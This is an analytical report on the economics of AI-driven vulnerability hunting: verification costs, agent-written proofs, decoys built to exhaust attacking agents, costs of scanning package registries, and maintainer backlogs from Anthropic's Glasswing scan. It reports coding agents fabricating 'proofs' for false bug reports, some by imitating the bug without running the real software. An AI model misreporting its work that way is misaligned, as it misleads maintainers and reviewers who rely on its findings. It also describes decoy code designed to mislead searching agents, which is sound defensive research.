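Suppose each candidate costs s to find and v to review, and a share r of the candidates are real. Finding and reviewing N candidates costs N × (s + v) and yields N × r confirmed vulnerabilities, so:

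cost per confirmed vulnerability = (search cost per candidate + review cost per candidate) ÷ share that are real

This is a simplified version of a formula from Pesoli and colleagues. The table applies it to a hypothetical search.

| Case | Search | Review | Share real | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $100 | 50% | $240 |
| Computing ten times cheaper | $2 | $100 | 50% | $204 |
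| Fewer false candidates | $20 | $100 | 90% | $133 |
| Review ten times cheaper | $20 | $10 | 50% | $60 |

Cheaper computing barely lowers the cost of a confirmed vulnerability, because review accounts for five-sixths of the cost of each candidate. Even if the search were free, each confirmed vulnerability would cost $200. A higher share of real candidates lowers the cost much more, since every false one also needs a full review. If only 5% of the candidates were real, each confirmed vulnerability would cost $2,400.

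The formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly rejected a tenth of the real flaws, each confirmed flaw would cost about 11% more.

### What a crash settles

Memory errors are quick to check because a crash oracle can test for them automatically. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a server that ran any input they submitted and reported whether it crashed the program. Each check took 10 to 30 seconds.

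Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real memory errors from ones the model has made up. This is fair when the input reaches the program the way an attacker's would, but the separation can fail when an agent writes its own test program to call a library's functions directly. If the test program passes a function a 50-byte buffer but gives its size as 100 bytes, the function may write past the end. AddressSanitizer will then report an error even though the mistake is in the test program.

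False crashes can outnumber real ones. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), AI-written test programs produced 43 false crashes and 15 real ones. *FuzzAgent* (2026) gives false-positive rates of 94% to over 99% for three earlier systems, and about 20% for its own system. Its agents reported 128 crashes as bugs. The researchers rejected 20 of these when they tried to reproduce the crashes. In 12 of those 20, the agent had missed a documented rule for calling the library function. The researchers dropped six more after hearing from maintainers.

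*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that when researchers offered AI-written test programs to 50 open-source projects, the maintainers worried most about crash reports that looked legitimate but came from a faulty test.

A real crash may still pose no security risk. Of the 112 real bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox, only 22 counted as vulnerabilities. At the $120 per candidate in the example above, that would be $611 per vulnerability.

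Someone who only reads the code can also mistake a dangerous flaw for a harmless one. Compilers often place a secret value next to a block of memory, so that an attacker who writes past the end of the block changes the value, which causes the program to stop. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw because of this protection. But FreeBSD's settings add it only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and this function held an array of integers. The researchers noticed the gap only because Mythos Preview tried to build an attack.

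### Flaws that cause no crash

Suppose a program lets support staff open any customer's account without a password. An agent can demonstrate that this works, but it is a flaw only if the developers didn't intend it, and they may not have documented their intention. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check isn't available for flaws in a program's logic. Steven Yu, who worked on the search of WordPress plugins, told Help Net Security that a person sometimes has to decide whether a feature is intentional or malicious, and that more training data won't solve this.

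Practical obstacles add to the cost. Yu says agents get stuck when a test requires a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. *Ulysses* (2026) reports that even with a finished attack on a web application, it can be hard to tell whether the attack triggered the flaw. It estimates that about half of published advisories lack a working proof.

Costs vary even among flaws that an agent can confirm by itself. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, the model cost an average of 5.1 cents per package for flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 13.6 cents for flaws that let an attacker alter the template from which a program's other objects inherit their properties.

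### What expert review adds

In the WordPress search, experts still needed 30 to 60 minutes to check each finding, even though the system had already tested each suspected attack and removed more than 80% of the false alarms.

Pesoli and colleagues estimate what it might have cost to review the 112 Firefox reports. They assume half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. The range is wide because the actual hours aren't public.

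Reviewers also have to judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic hired security contractors to check its model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. They disagreed with the model on about 22 reports, roughly four of them by more than one level.

This suggests that a model can do a useful first sort by severity, but the agreement may overstate how well it does so. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors, so most of the 198 may have had the same one or two ratings. A model that rated every report "high" could then often match the contractors without distinguishing between reports. Agreement would also rise if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. Garrity also reports that maintainers rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does, which is another reason for caution.

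### Proofs written by agents

Software can do some of the reviewers' work. The simplest method is to have a second model check whether a report is real, as Anthropic's harness does. Requiring a proof that somebody can run is more reliable.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 192 bug reports, half real and half false, about seven large programs. Each agent had to write a working demonstration of the bug or state that it couldn't. Ordinary coding agents judged the reports poorly. Claude Code produced a supposed proof for 96% of the false reports, and Codex did so for 85%. Some of these supposed proofs were separate programs that imitated the bug without running the real software.

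AnyPoC uses three agents. The first checks a bug report's claims against the code, the second writes and runs a proof, and the third reruns the proof in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning. The Claude version rejected 85% of false reports at $5.02 per report, and the Codex version rejected 96% at $2.61. Both cost about twice as much as ordinary agents using the same models. Of the 96 real bugs, the Claude version produced valid proofs for only 62 and the Codex version for only 61.

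Half of the test set probably favoured AnyPoC, which had already rejected the false reports in that half and had done the checking in the campaign that produced the real ones. The other half came from people who had reported bugs to the projects. On these reports, the Codex version rejected 47 of 48 false ones but proved only 26 of 48 real bugs.

The table applies those rates to 1,000 hypothetical candidates, of which 5% are real. As before, each candidate costs $20 to find and $100 for an expert to review.

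| Procedure | Search | Automatic check | Expert review | Confirmed | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review everything | $20,000 | – | $100,000 | 50 | $2,400 |
| Experts review only candidates with a proof | $20,000 | $2,610 | $4,800 | 27 | about $1,010 |

The automatic check more than halves the price of a confirmed flaw, but it misses 23 of the 50 real ones. It also makes that price depend more on computing costs. If the search became ten times cheaper, the price would fall only to $2,040 with experts reviewing everything, but to about $350 with the automatic check. An operator with a good automatic check would therefore have a strong reason to search more.

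Three of the researchers used AnyPoC to narrow about 2,700 candidates down to 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108. Most of these were not known to be vulnerabilities, and only two have CVE numbers. Some of the proofs didn't involve a crash. One timed two nearly identical calculations in Firefox, and the first took 165 milliseconds while the second took five. A proof like this works when the expected behaviour is obvious, and here the two calculations should have taken about the same time.

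Attacks on known flaws can be tested more strictly because they can be run against a patched version of the program. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) puts the median cost of turning a published flaw into a verified attack at $2.83. Agents succeeded with 2,183 of 3,029 flaws, according to Callahan (2026), a news analysis also titled *The $3 Exploit*. An attack counted only if it failed against the patched version and a harmless input didn't produce the same sign of success. The median appears to cover only successful attacks, which would leave out what the agents spent on the other 846 flaws. A search for unknown flaws can't use the patched-version test until somebody has written the patch.

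### Proving that an attacker gains something

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also tests whether a flaw is useful to an attacker. The system hides a secret in a running copy of the program and challenges an agent to obtain it. To test a flaw that exposes files, it puts the secret in a file that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. To test a login flaw, it puts a gateway in front of the protected pages that returns the secret to any request that gets through without logging in. An agent that reports the right secret must have got past the login.

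Somebody still has to decide which pages need protection, but only once for each setup of the program instead of once for each candidate. That could make many logic flaws much cheaper to confirm. The method has no test for some kinds of flaws, such as attacks that run in a visitor's browser, and experts would have to design new tests for other kinds of harm.

Shakevsky and colleagues ran the system on 50 widely used projects, at a total cost of $2,828.

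| Stage | Number | $2,828 divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 17,574 | $0.16 |
| Proof that the flaw exists, using a crash or a failed safety check | 1,212 | $2.33 |
| Proof that an attacker gains something | 510 | $5.55 |

Fewer than half of the flaws with a proof of the first kind led to a successful attack. The share varied widely between projects, with 63 out of 100 in the database MariaDB and three out of 180 in FreeBSD. The agents may have missed ways to exploit the others, so a failed attempt doesn't mean a flaw is harmless.

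The $5.55 figure excludes the researchers' work reviewing every test environment. They had time to select only 100 of the 510 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers when they published. Nobody yet knows how many of the 510 would be accepted by the maintainers, who may regard some of the attacks as outside what their software promises to prevent.

### Decoys that use up an agent's budget

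A successful attack confirms a flaw, but when an attack fails, a better attempt might still work. False leads can therefore take up much of a search. Zhang and colleagues designed decoys that exploit this by being very hard to rule out.

The researchers used 70 versions of 33 open-source projects and added five decoys to each. They based each decoy on the sequence of function calls behind a real, published flaw, and adapted it to fit the surrounding code. The dangerous-looking operation at the end of the sequence can never run, because it depends on a condition that no input can meet.

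In one version of the condition, the defender multiplies two secret prime numbers and puts only the product in the code. With the primes 3 and 7, the product is 21. The code might then run the dangerous operation only if it receives a number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Such a square would leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which no square does, so the defender knows the operation can never run. The real primes have about 300 digits each, and the best known way for anyone else to reach the same conclusion is to factor the product, which is extremely hard at that size.

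Five models searched every project with and without the decoys, and each search was limited to three hours and 300 rounds. The models used 31% to 52% of their output tokens to investigate decoys. Those that used the largest share on decoys also had the largest drops in real flaws found, which ranged from 39% to 60%.

A further test with one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, suggests that the agent found fewer real flaws more because it was checking decoys than because it had extra code to read. When the researchers added harmless code with no apparent flaw, the agent still used tokens on it, but the number of real flaws it found fell much less.

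Warning the agent about decoys helped only partly. When warned, Qwen3.8-Flash still found 37% fewer flaws with decoys present than without them. The warning also led it to find fewer flaws in projects without decoys, probably because the agent became suspicious of real flaws. While searching OpenSC, a smart-card program, the agent concluded that the added files were "pure decoys", then immediately resumed investigating a function connected to one of them.

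The effect went in the same direction in all five models, so it is unlikely to be chance. The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers ran each setting only once. They left out Claude and GPT models, which refused the task, and relied on a model to judge which steps concerned decoys.

The decoys took the defender relatively little time to add. Preparing the material for all 70 versions took 30 hours, and inserting five decoys took about 69 minutes per version. But they made the source code 14% larger, and in an open-source project they would waste the budgets of friendly researchers as well as attackers.

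### The "Bugonomics" argument

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the study of how the value of security work changes as parts of it get cheaper. They treat a candidate, a confirmed flaw, a proof of its impact, a tested patch and a working attack as separate products. As AI makes candidates cheap, they expect value to shift to the products that are still costly to make. For defenders, these are reports with a proof, a patch and tests that a maintainer can review quickly, and for attackers, they are reliable attacks that nobody else knows about.

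Pesoli and colleagues predict that bounty programmes will pay less for bare suspicions and more for well-documented reports. They cite Google, which adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards in April 2026 to favour the reports it finds most useful. That fits the prediction, but one company's change is weak evidence of a general shift.

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE disagrees that finding flaws is losing its value. Vlcek notes that the highest prices offered for attacks rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and are now $7 million to $9 million. Vlcek accepts that a flaw is worth little if anyone can find it by giving a public model a generic prompt, but thinks flaws that only one searcher can find are becoming more valuable. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has a stake in this conclusion.

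The prices don't settle the dispute. They are for complete attacks, so we can't tell from them how much of the value comes from finding the flaws. Offers for iPhone attacks had already reached $7 million in 2024, before the large AI searches of 2026, and people in the industry attributed the increases to phones and browsers becoming harder to attack. Pesoli and colleagues also agree with Vlcek that exclusive attacks will keep their value.

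Confirmation may not stay expensive, which is a harder problem for the argument. If Antiproof's results hold up, proving that a flaw is exploitable could soon cost a few dollars, and confirmed flaws would lose value just as candidates have. Pesoli and colleagues allow for this possibility. But if value moves to whatever is scarce at the time, no outcome could prove the argument wrong. It is testable only if its proponents specify in advance what will be scarce, as Pesoli and colleagues do when they predict that maintainers' review and release work will be the bottleneck.

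Even if that prediction is right, scarce work doesn't always earn more. Volunteer maintainers, for example, mostly handle the extra reports unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues say their model covers the costs of each stage and doesn't try to predict market prices, so it is better evidence of where work will pile up than of where money will go. Researchers could test the claim about value by tracking, over several years, what bounty programmes pay for equally severe flaws reported with and without a proof and a patch.

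## What it would cost to scan a whole package ecosystem

Programmers usually build on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published for reuse. They download them from registries, public catalogues such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A flaw in one popular package can make thousands of programs vulnerable. Scanning a million packages once would cost $33 million at one published price for an AI search and $20 billion at another.

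The estimate itself is simple:

yearly cost = packages × cost per scan × scans per year + candidates × cost of checking each

Every quantity in it is uncertain, including the number of packages.

### How many packages there are

| Registry | Software | Packages | Releases added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 5.59 million | 11.18 million |
| PyPI | Python | 821,300 | 1.54 million |
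| Maven Central | Java | 808,600 | 3.3 million |
| NuGet | .NET | 760,100 | 2.4 million |
| crates.io | Rust | 200,650 | – |
| Debian 13 | Linux distribution | 69,830 | – |

The figures for npm, PyPI, Maven Central and NuGet run to the end of 2025 and come from Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). The Rust count is for October 2025 and comes from *state of the rust ecosystem* (2025). Debian (2025) gave its own count in August 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *a year of new package ecosystems* (2026) lists nearly 14 million packages across more than 80 registries.

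Sources count packages differently. Ecosyste.ms lists only 34,734 for Debian, probably because Debian often builds several installable packages from one set of source code. A scanner would need to read that code only once, so the lower number is the better basis for an estimate. For PyPI, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counts 736,344 packages with at least one version, well below Sonatype's total.

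Many packages are duplicates or junk. Over 20,000 PyPI packages have names starting with "odoo", and some are variants for different versions of the business program Odoo. The security company Xygeni describes a tool that automatically republishes npm packages on Maven Central. Sonatype reports that self-replicating malware added 171,740 malicious packages to npm within a few months.

Abandoned packages are harder to rule out. Lib.rs' *Growth of the crates.io registry* reports that half of all Rust packages had their first and last releases no more than a week apart. Its figures seem to date from about 2024. But people still use many old packages. Among Rust packages with over 10,000 downloads, 38.6% had gone more than two years without an update. Some of these are finished, and others may have no one left to fix them.

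An older analysis, Tidelift's *managing the complexities of modular software*, found that only about 30% of packages in selected registries had a public project depending on them. At that rate, public projects would depend on about 1.7 million npm packages. The total number in use would be higher, because Tidelift couldn't see private projects.

Most packages are also small. About 85% of the Rust packages that Lib.rs measured were at most 50 kilobytes compressed, though a few thousand exceeded a megabyte. Debian's packages are bigger. Its 1.46 billion lines of code average about 21,000 per installable package, or 42,000 if the lower package count is right. PyPI's total of 43.6 terabytes is a poor guide to scanning costs because it includes compiled files for many versions of the same code. A single project, the test builds of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, takes up 665 gigabytes.

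### Three totals from two prices

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, and Revelio's $300 search of nine projects averaged about $33 each.

| Packages or projects | Cost of each scan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000,000 | $33 | $33 million |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion |

The two prices are for very different searches. The $33 per project paid for one scan by two fairly cheap models, while the $20,000 paid for about a thousand runs of a much stronger model.

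Neither price is safe to apply to an average package. Revelio looks for memory errors in C and C++ code, and its targets were already in Google's fuzzing programme, so other people had worked out how to build and test them. Most npm packages are written in JavaScript, which manages memory automatically, so a $33 scan of one would have to look for other kinds of flaws, usually without a crash to confirm them.

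The $20,000 price has the opposite problem, because OpenBSD is far larger than a typical package. A thousand runs on a package with ten files would be a hundred runs per file, most of them repeating earlier work. One $20 run per file would cost $200 per package, or $200 million for a million packages of that size. This may be a more sensible estimate for a deep scan, but a run on a short, simple file could cost much less than $20.

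Reading the code once is only a small part of the cost of a search, most of which comes from rereading code, reasoning about it and testing ideas. All of Debian is about 15 billion tokens, assuming ten tokens per line. Mythos 5.1 could read that once for about $150,000, or $2 per package, at its normal price. Scanning it at Revelio's price would cost $2.3 million, even though Revelio uses cheaper models.

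### Scans that have already happened

The security company Sansec scanned the 5,000 most downloaded extensions for Magento, a program for running online shops, and published the results in *Claude finds 353 zero-days on Packagist* (2026). An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 read the extensions and reported 447 possible flaws. A second agent installed each suspect extension in a fresh test shop and tried to exploit the reported flaws, succeeding with 353. The scan cost about $10,000, or $2 per extension and $28 per reproduced flaw. Sansec checked 30% of the results by hand and found no false positives, though the agents had misclassified some flaws.

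At $2 each, scanning a million packages would cost $2 million. Sansec believes the same design would work for any registry, but several things kept the price of its own scan down. The agent looked only for serious flaws that an attacker could use without an administrator's account. It made a single pass and read only the latest version of each extension, although many shops run older ones. The extensions all plug into the same program, so one standard test shop worked for all 5,000. Python packages don't share a host program, so an agent might have to work out how to run each one.

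Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports a broader search but doesn't give its cost. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products. In two months, its system scanned 3,915 open-source projects, most with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and reported 14,090 flaws that it had reproduced in a clean environment.

| Language | Projects | Flaws | Flaws per project |
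|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |

The JavaScript and Go projects were mostly small packages, while the other rows include many large applications and servers. The 70 projects in C, C++, Java and PHP made up under 2% of all projects but had 46% of the flaws. An average from large projects would therefore greatly overstate how many flaws a scan of npm would find. Memory and calculation errors, the closest match to what Revelio looks for, were 4% of the flaws.

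At Unit 42's pace, scanning a million projects would take about 43 years. Adding machines would shorten that time, but the extra machines would cost money.

Anthropic's search had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026. The Rust Foundation started with just over 200 packages, about 0.1% of the Rust registry. Datadog, a monitoring company, has extended its language-model scanner to whole registries, but the scanner looks for deliberately malicious packages, which is a different task from finding accidental bugs.

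### How the total changes

The table starts with scanning a million packages once each, at $33 per scan, and changes one assumption at a time. The build-failure rate, labour prices and shortlist size are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| One scan of each package at $33 | $33 million |
| Scan only the 30% that public projects depend on | $10 million |
| Packages need ten times as much work because they are larger | $330 million |
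| 30% need an hour of an engineer's time, at $100, before they run | $63 million |
| Model prices fall by 90% | $3.3 million |
| Scan again after each release, 2.3 times a year | $76 million |
| A person checks 1.3 candidates per package, at $100 each | $163 million |
| Screen every package for $2, then spend $20,000 on the top 1% | $202 million |

Checking the results could easily cost more than the search. If model prices fell by 90% but a person still had to check 1.3 candidates per package, the total would fall only from $163 million to about $133 million. But at Sansec's rate of nine candidates per hundred packages, checking would add just $9 million. Checking is also a smaller share of the total for large projects. Anthropic's model had produced about 23 candidates per project by May, so checking the candidates from a thousand projects would add $2.3 million to a $20 million search.

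Build failures can make a scan look cheaper. Some Rust packages would not build in Lib.rs's tests, for instance because they needed Windows or unusual C libraries. If a scanner gives up on such packages after a few dollars, its average cost per package falls because it has tested less code. A cost per package is only meaningful if the operator also reports how many packages ran.

The figure of 2.3 scans a year is the average number of releases per package in 2025 across npm, PyPI, Maven Central and NuGet. After a small change, reading only the changed code would avoid most of the expense of a full rescan. Even so, Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, says good automatic review of each change can cost more than open-source developers can afford.

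Better tools are another reason to rescan. Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence* reports that its engineer, Jacob Finkelman, rescanned some recently scanned packages because the scanner had improved. Scanning old releases would add to the cost. The same four registries hold about 113 million releases, and scanning every one at $33 each would cost $3.7 billion. Almost nobody would want to do this, because many releases contain nearly the same code, but scanning only the latest version misses flaws in the old versions that people still run.

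### Who could pay for it

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Patching all security relevant open source software*, estimates the cost of finding and fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source code. The median estimate is about $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion because a few extremely expensive scenarios raise it.

The low end happens to be close to the $33 million total, but the two estimates cover different work. The forum estimate includes writing fixes but leaves out project setup, human reviewers and test machines, so according to the post it is probably too low. An AI model generated the calculation and a person adjusted it. The post quotes token prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old and cheap model, but says a capable bug hunter would cost more. The range is too wide to show whether the job would cost millions or billions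 of dollars.

Project Glasswing is probably the largest pool of money for this kind of search. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, enough for three million scans at $33 each, 5,000 at $20,000 each, or only about 80 searches on the scale of OpenAI's October search of Linux. The credits also cover the partners' own private software, so only part of them is available for open-source code. The $100 million is based on the price customers pay, which is probably far more than the computing costs Anthropic.

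Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, 4% of the value of the credits. The credits can't be used to pay maintainers to review patches. If checking for a scan of a million packages cost $130 million, the cash would cover only 3% of it, even though the credits could cover the computing three times over.

Other funding is small or has wider purposes. The forum post cites $600,000 from Google for open-source fuzzing and about €340 million that the European Union's Next Generation Internet programme spent on open-source software between 2018 and 2025. A government or a large company could afford a single shallow scan of a million packages. A $20 billion scan would cost 200 times as much as all the Glasswing credits.

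### Which packages to scan first

With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with the packages that the most software depends on. Ecosyste.ms' *Critical Open Source Packages* lists those that account for 80% of downloads or dependent projects in their ecosystem. According to the podcast Open Source Security (2025), Andrew Nesbitt of Ecosyste.ms is also developing a measure called "blast radius", which counts the projects that depend on a particular version of a package.

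A rough formula shows why this order makes sense:

benefit of a scan ≈ chance of finding a serious flaw × number of systems that get the fix

Suppose a million systems use one package, and a scan has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw in it. Another package has only a thousand users, but it is so badly written that the chance is 50%. Scanning the first would protect an expected 20,000 systems, and scanning the second would protect 500. But if repeated scans of the first package cut the chance of finding anything new to 0.05%, the two would be equally good targets. This may happen quickly if operators all start with the same list of packages.

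Unit 42 found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software used, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of those flaws through its own code. Its system produced a working attack on the application in 2,776 of these cases. But a flawed dependency doesn't always put a program at risk, because the program may never call the faulty part.

Counting dependents misses programs that people run directly. Few other projects import a web shop or a mail server, but attackers can reach both over the internet. The 17 PHP projects in Unit 42's search include such software, and they averaged more flaws than any other group. The count also misses private use, as Tidelift noted, and counting only direct dependents misses packages used several steps down a dependency chain. The JavaScript test tool Jest, for example, relies indirectly on to-regex-range, a tiny package that turns ranges of numbers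 into search patterns and that few Jest users have chosen to install.

Download counts are also biased, because many companies rebuild their software automatically and download the same packages each time. Sonatype found that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 86% of downloads from Maven Central. A package can therefore rank highly because a few companies rebuild often.

Popularity is also a poor guide to where the flaws are. In Sansec's data, the vulnerable extensions averaged 25,904 downloads and the others 37,426, but that difference could be due to chance. Open Source Security (2026) reports that people who search with language models keep finding vulnerabilities in both large and small projects.

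The Rust Foundation therefore combines popularity with signs of risk. Its database records whether a package turns off some of Rust's memory protections and whether it runs a script at build time, which could affect the developer's computer. It also records which packages other groups are scanning, so that maintainers don't get the same report twice.

### One bug against all of them

Scanning can cost an attacker less than a defender, because the attacker can stop at the first bug and the defender has to find them all. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 500 packages, and five of them contain a flaw that a $33 scan would find. An attacker who scans them in random order will find the first flaw after about 84 packages on average, at a cost of about $2,800. The company has to pay $16,500 to scan all 500. Hou and colleagues, who built Revelio, point out that attackers can now afford to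 scan every public codebase their target depends on.

The company's disadvantage is smaller than it looks because many others use the same packages and could share the cost of scanning them. If a thousand companies did so, each would pay $16.50, and each fix would protect them all. If they scanned separately, they would spend $16.5 million in total to find the same five flaws.

LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, quotes a more ambitious version of this argument. Attackers have benefited from bugs that only people could find, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single bug. If machines can find every bug that people can, defenders can find them cheaply, and the attacker's long-term advantage shrinks.

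How much a defender's search protects a program depends on how complete the search is. If a program has 20 flaws and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one, it still has an 88% chance of missing at least one. The missed flaws should be expensive to find with the same tool, so the search makes an attack harder. But an attacker with a different model may find them easily, since models often miss different bugs.

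Defenders also have to get the fix installed. A message on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) describes what happens when a flaw is three levels down a chain of Rust packages. Every package in between may need a new release, and every program at the end of the chain has to switch to the new versions. Until a program switches, it remains vulnerable. Unit 42 puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. Sonatype finds that people still download vulnerable versions in large numbers after a fix is available.

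Attackers can also read a published fix to work out the original flaw. Prossimo advises developers to search for similar mistakes before they release a fix, because attackers will start looking for them as soon as it is public. So a defensive scan protects people who update quickly but may temporarily increase the danger for everyone else.

Some packages have no obvious person to ask for a fix. Rust Digger counts 31,881 Rust packages with no website or public source repository listed. An AI system can still scan them because the registry distributes their code. An attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it immediately, but a defender must first track down a maintainer.

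## How many reports maintainers can handle

Maintainers have to deal with each report alongside those from everyone else who has searched the same code. In 2026, several well-known projects received reports faster than their maintainers could comfortably assess them. The fullest public record is Anthropic's count of its own findings. The share of its reported flaws with a known fix rose from one in 16 in May to one in eight in November, but the number without a known fix almost tripled.

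### Anthropic's open-source scan

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic counted 23,019 candidate bugs, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. These rates may not hold for the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, which were not part of this sample.

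Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports to 281 projects on that day, and 97 known fixes. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these reports before reviewers checked them, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review.

The share of flaws with a fix depended heavily on severity. Anthropic gives separate counts for high and critical flaws, and subtracting them from the totals gives the second row below.

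| Severity | Reported by May 22 | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Medium or low | 1,066 | 22 | 2% |
| All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |

Maintainers probably dealt with the most dangerous flaws first. They may also have found more false alarms among the lower-rated reports, because about nine in ten of those had been sent unchecked. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws.

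The next table compares the May figures with those on Anthropic's dashboard for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | – | 3,635 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports by November. Known fixes rose from about 1.5 a day before May 22 to 3.2 a day afterwards, but Anthropic was sending about 21 reports a day.

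Anthropic has its own growing queue of unreviewed candidates. Between May and November, its models added about 91 a day, while the outside firms reviewed at most 28 a day. Even at 28 a day and with no new candidates, the firms would need about three years to review the rest. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

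In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for projects willing to check the findings themselves. The service shortens Anthropic's queue by moving that checking to maintainers who have agreed to do it.

### Sixteen and a half reports for every fix

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* covers a study by the security firm Tuskira, which concluded that bugs were being found about 16.5 times as fast as they were being fixed. The ratio is the 1,596 reports as of May 22 divided by the 97 fixes. Over the nine weeks Tuskira studied, there were an average of about 25 reports and 1.5 fixes a day.

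The ratio doesn't really compare discovery with repair. The article calls the 1,596 flaws "verified", but reviewers had checked fewer than a third of them. Counting every candidate as a discovery would give a ratio of 237 to one, but that would be no more meaningful, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

The ratio also counts reports that maintainers had only just received. Suppose Anthropic sends reports at a steady rate for nine weeks and maintainers fix every flaw 59 days after hearing about it. At the end, only the reports from the first four days would have led to fixes, so reports would outnumber fixes by about 16 to one, even though maintainers were fixing every flaw within the usual 90 days. The count of 97 fixes was probably also too low, because it missed some unannounced fixes.

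By November, the gap was no longer mostly due to reports being too recent to have been fixed. Every report from before May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known fixes had been for those first 1,596 reports, 61% of those reports would still have had no known fix. The true share is uncertain, because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports and may have missed unannounced fixes. The ratio of all reports to all known fixes had fallen only to eight to one.

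In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a high or critical flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only the 75 flaws that already had fixes, it would understate how long fixes take, because it leaves out the other 455, including all the slowest ones.

### VulnCheck's audit

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck checks Anthropic's totals against the company's public ledger, which lists a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. He counts 7,349 entries in November. Only 217 were marked "fixed", while 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity calls this a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September.

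The ledger seems to be a poor measure of how many bugs have been fixed. The number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 in September to 629 in November. The ledger also seems incomplete because Garrity's own records contain 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. This is possibly because the ledger leaves out most details of a finding until the finding's disclosure period ends. But Anthropic hasn't explained the mismatch, and Garrity is right that an outsider can't reconcile the two counts.

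Garrity also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%, but most of those candidates have never reached a maintainer. Dividing the dashboard's 629 fixes by the 5,087 reports that maintainers have received gives 12%, which is still low.

The number of findings labelled as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic uses this label only for copies of its own findings, so the increase reflects its November clean-up. Garrity is therefore wrong to take it as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held on to them.

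Maintainers may still have spent time on those duplicates before the clean-up removed them from the totals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who had asked for them. After the clean-up, the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports. If duplicates account for most of the difference, maintainers had received well over a thousand repeat reports.

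Some evidence supports Garrity's broader worry about delay. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an earlier case in which AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These numbers are small, but they cover only findings whose details are public, and the thousands of confirmed flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported are getting older.

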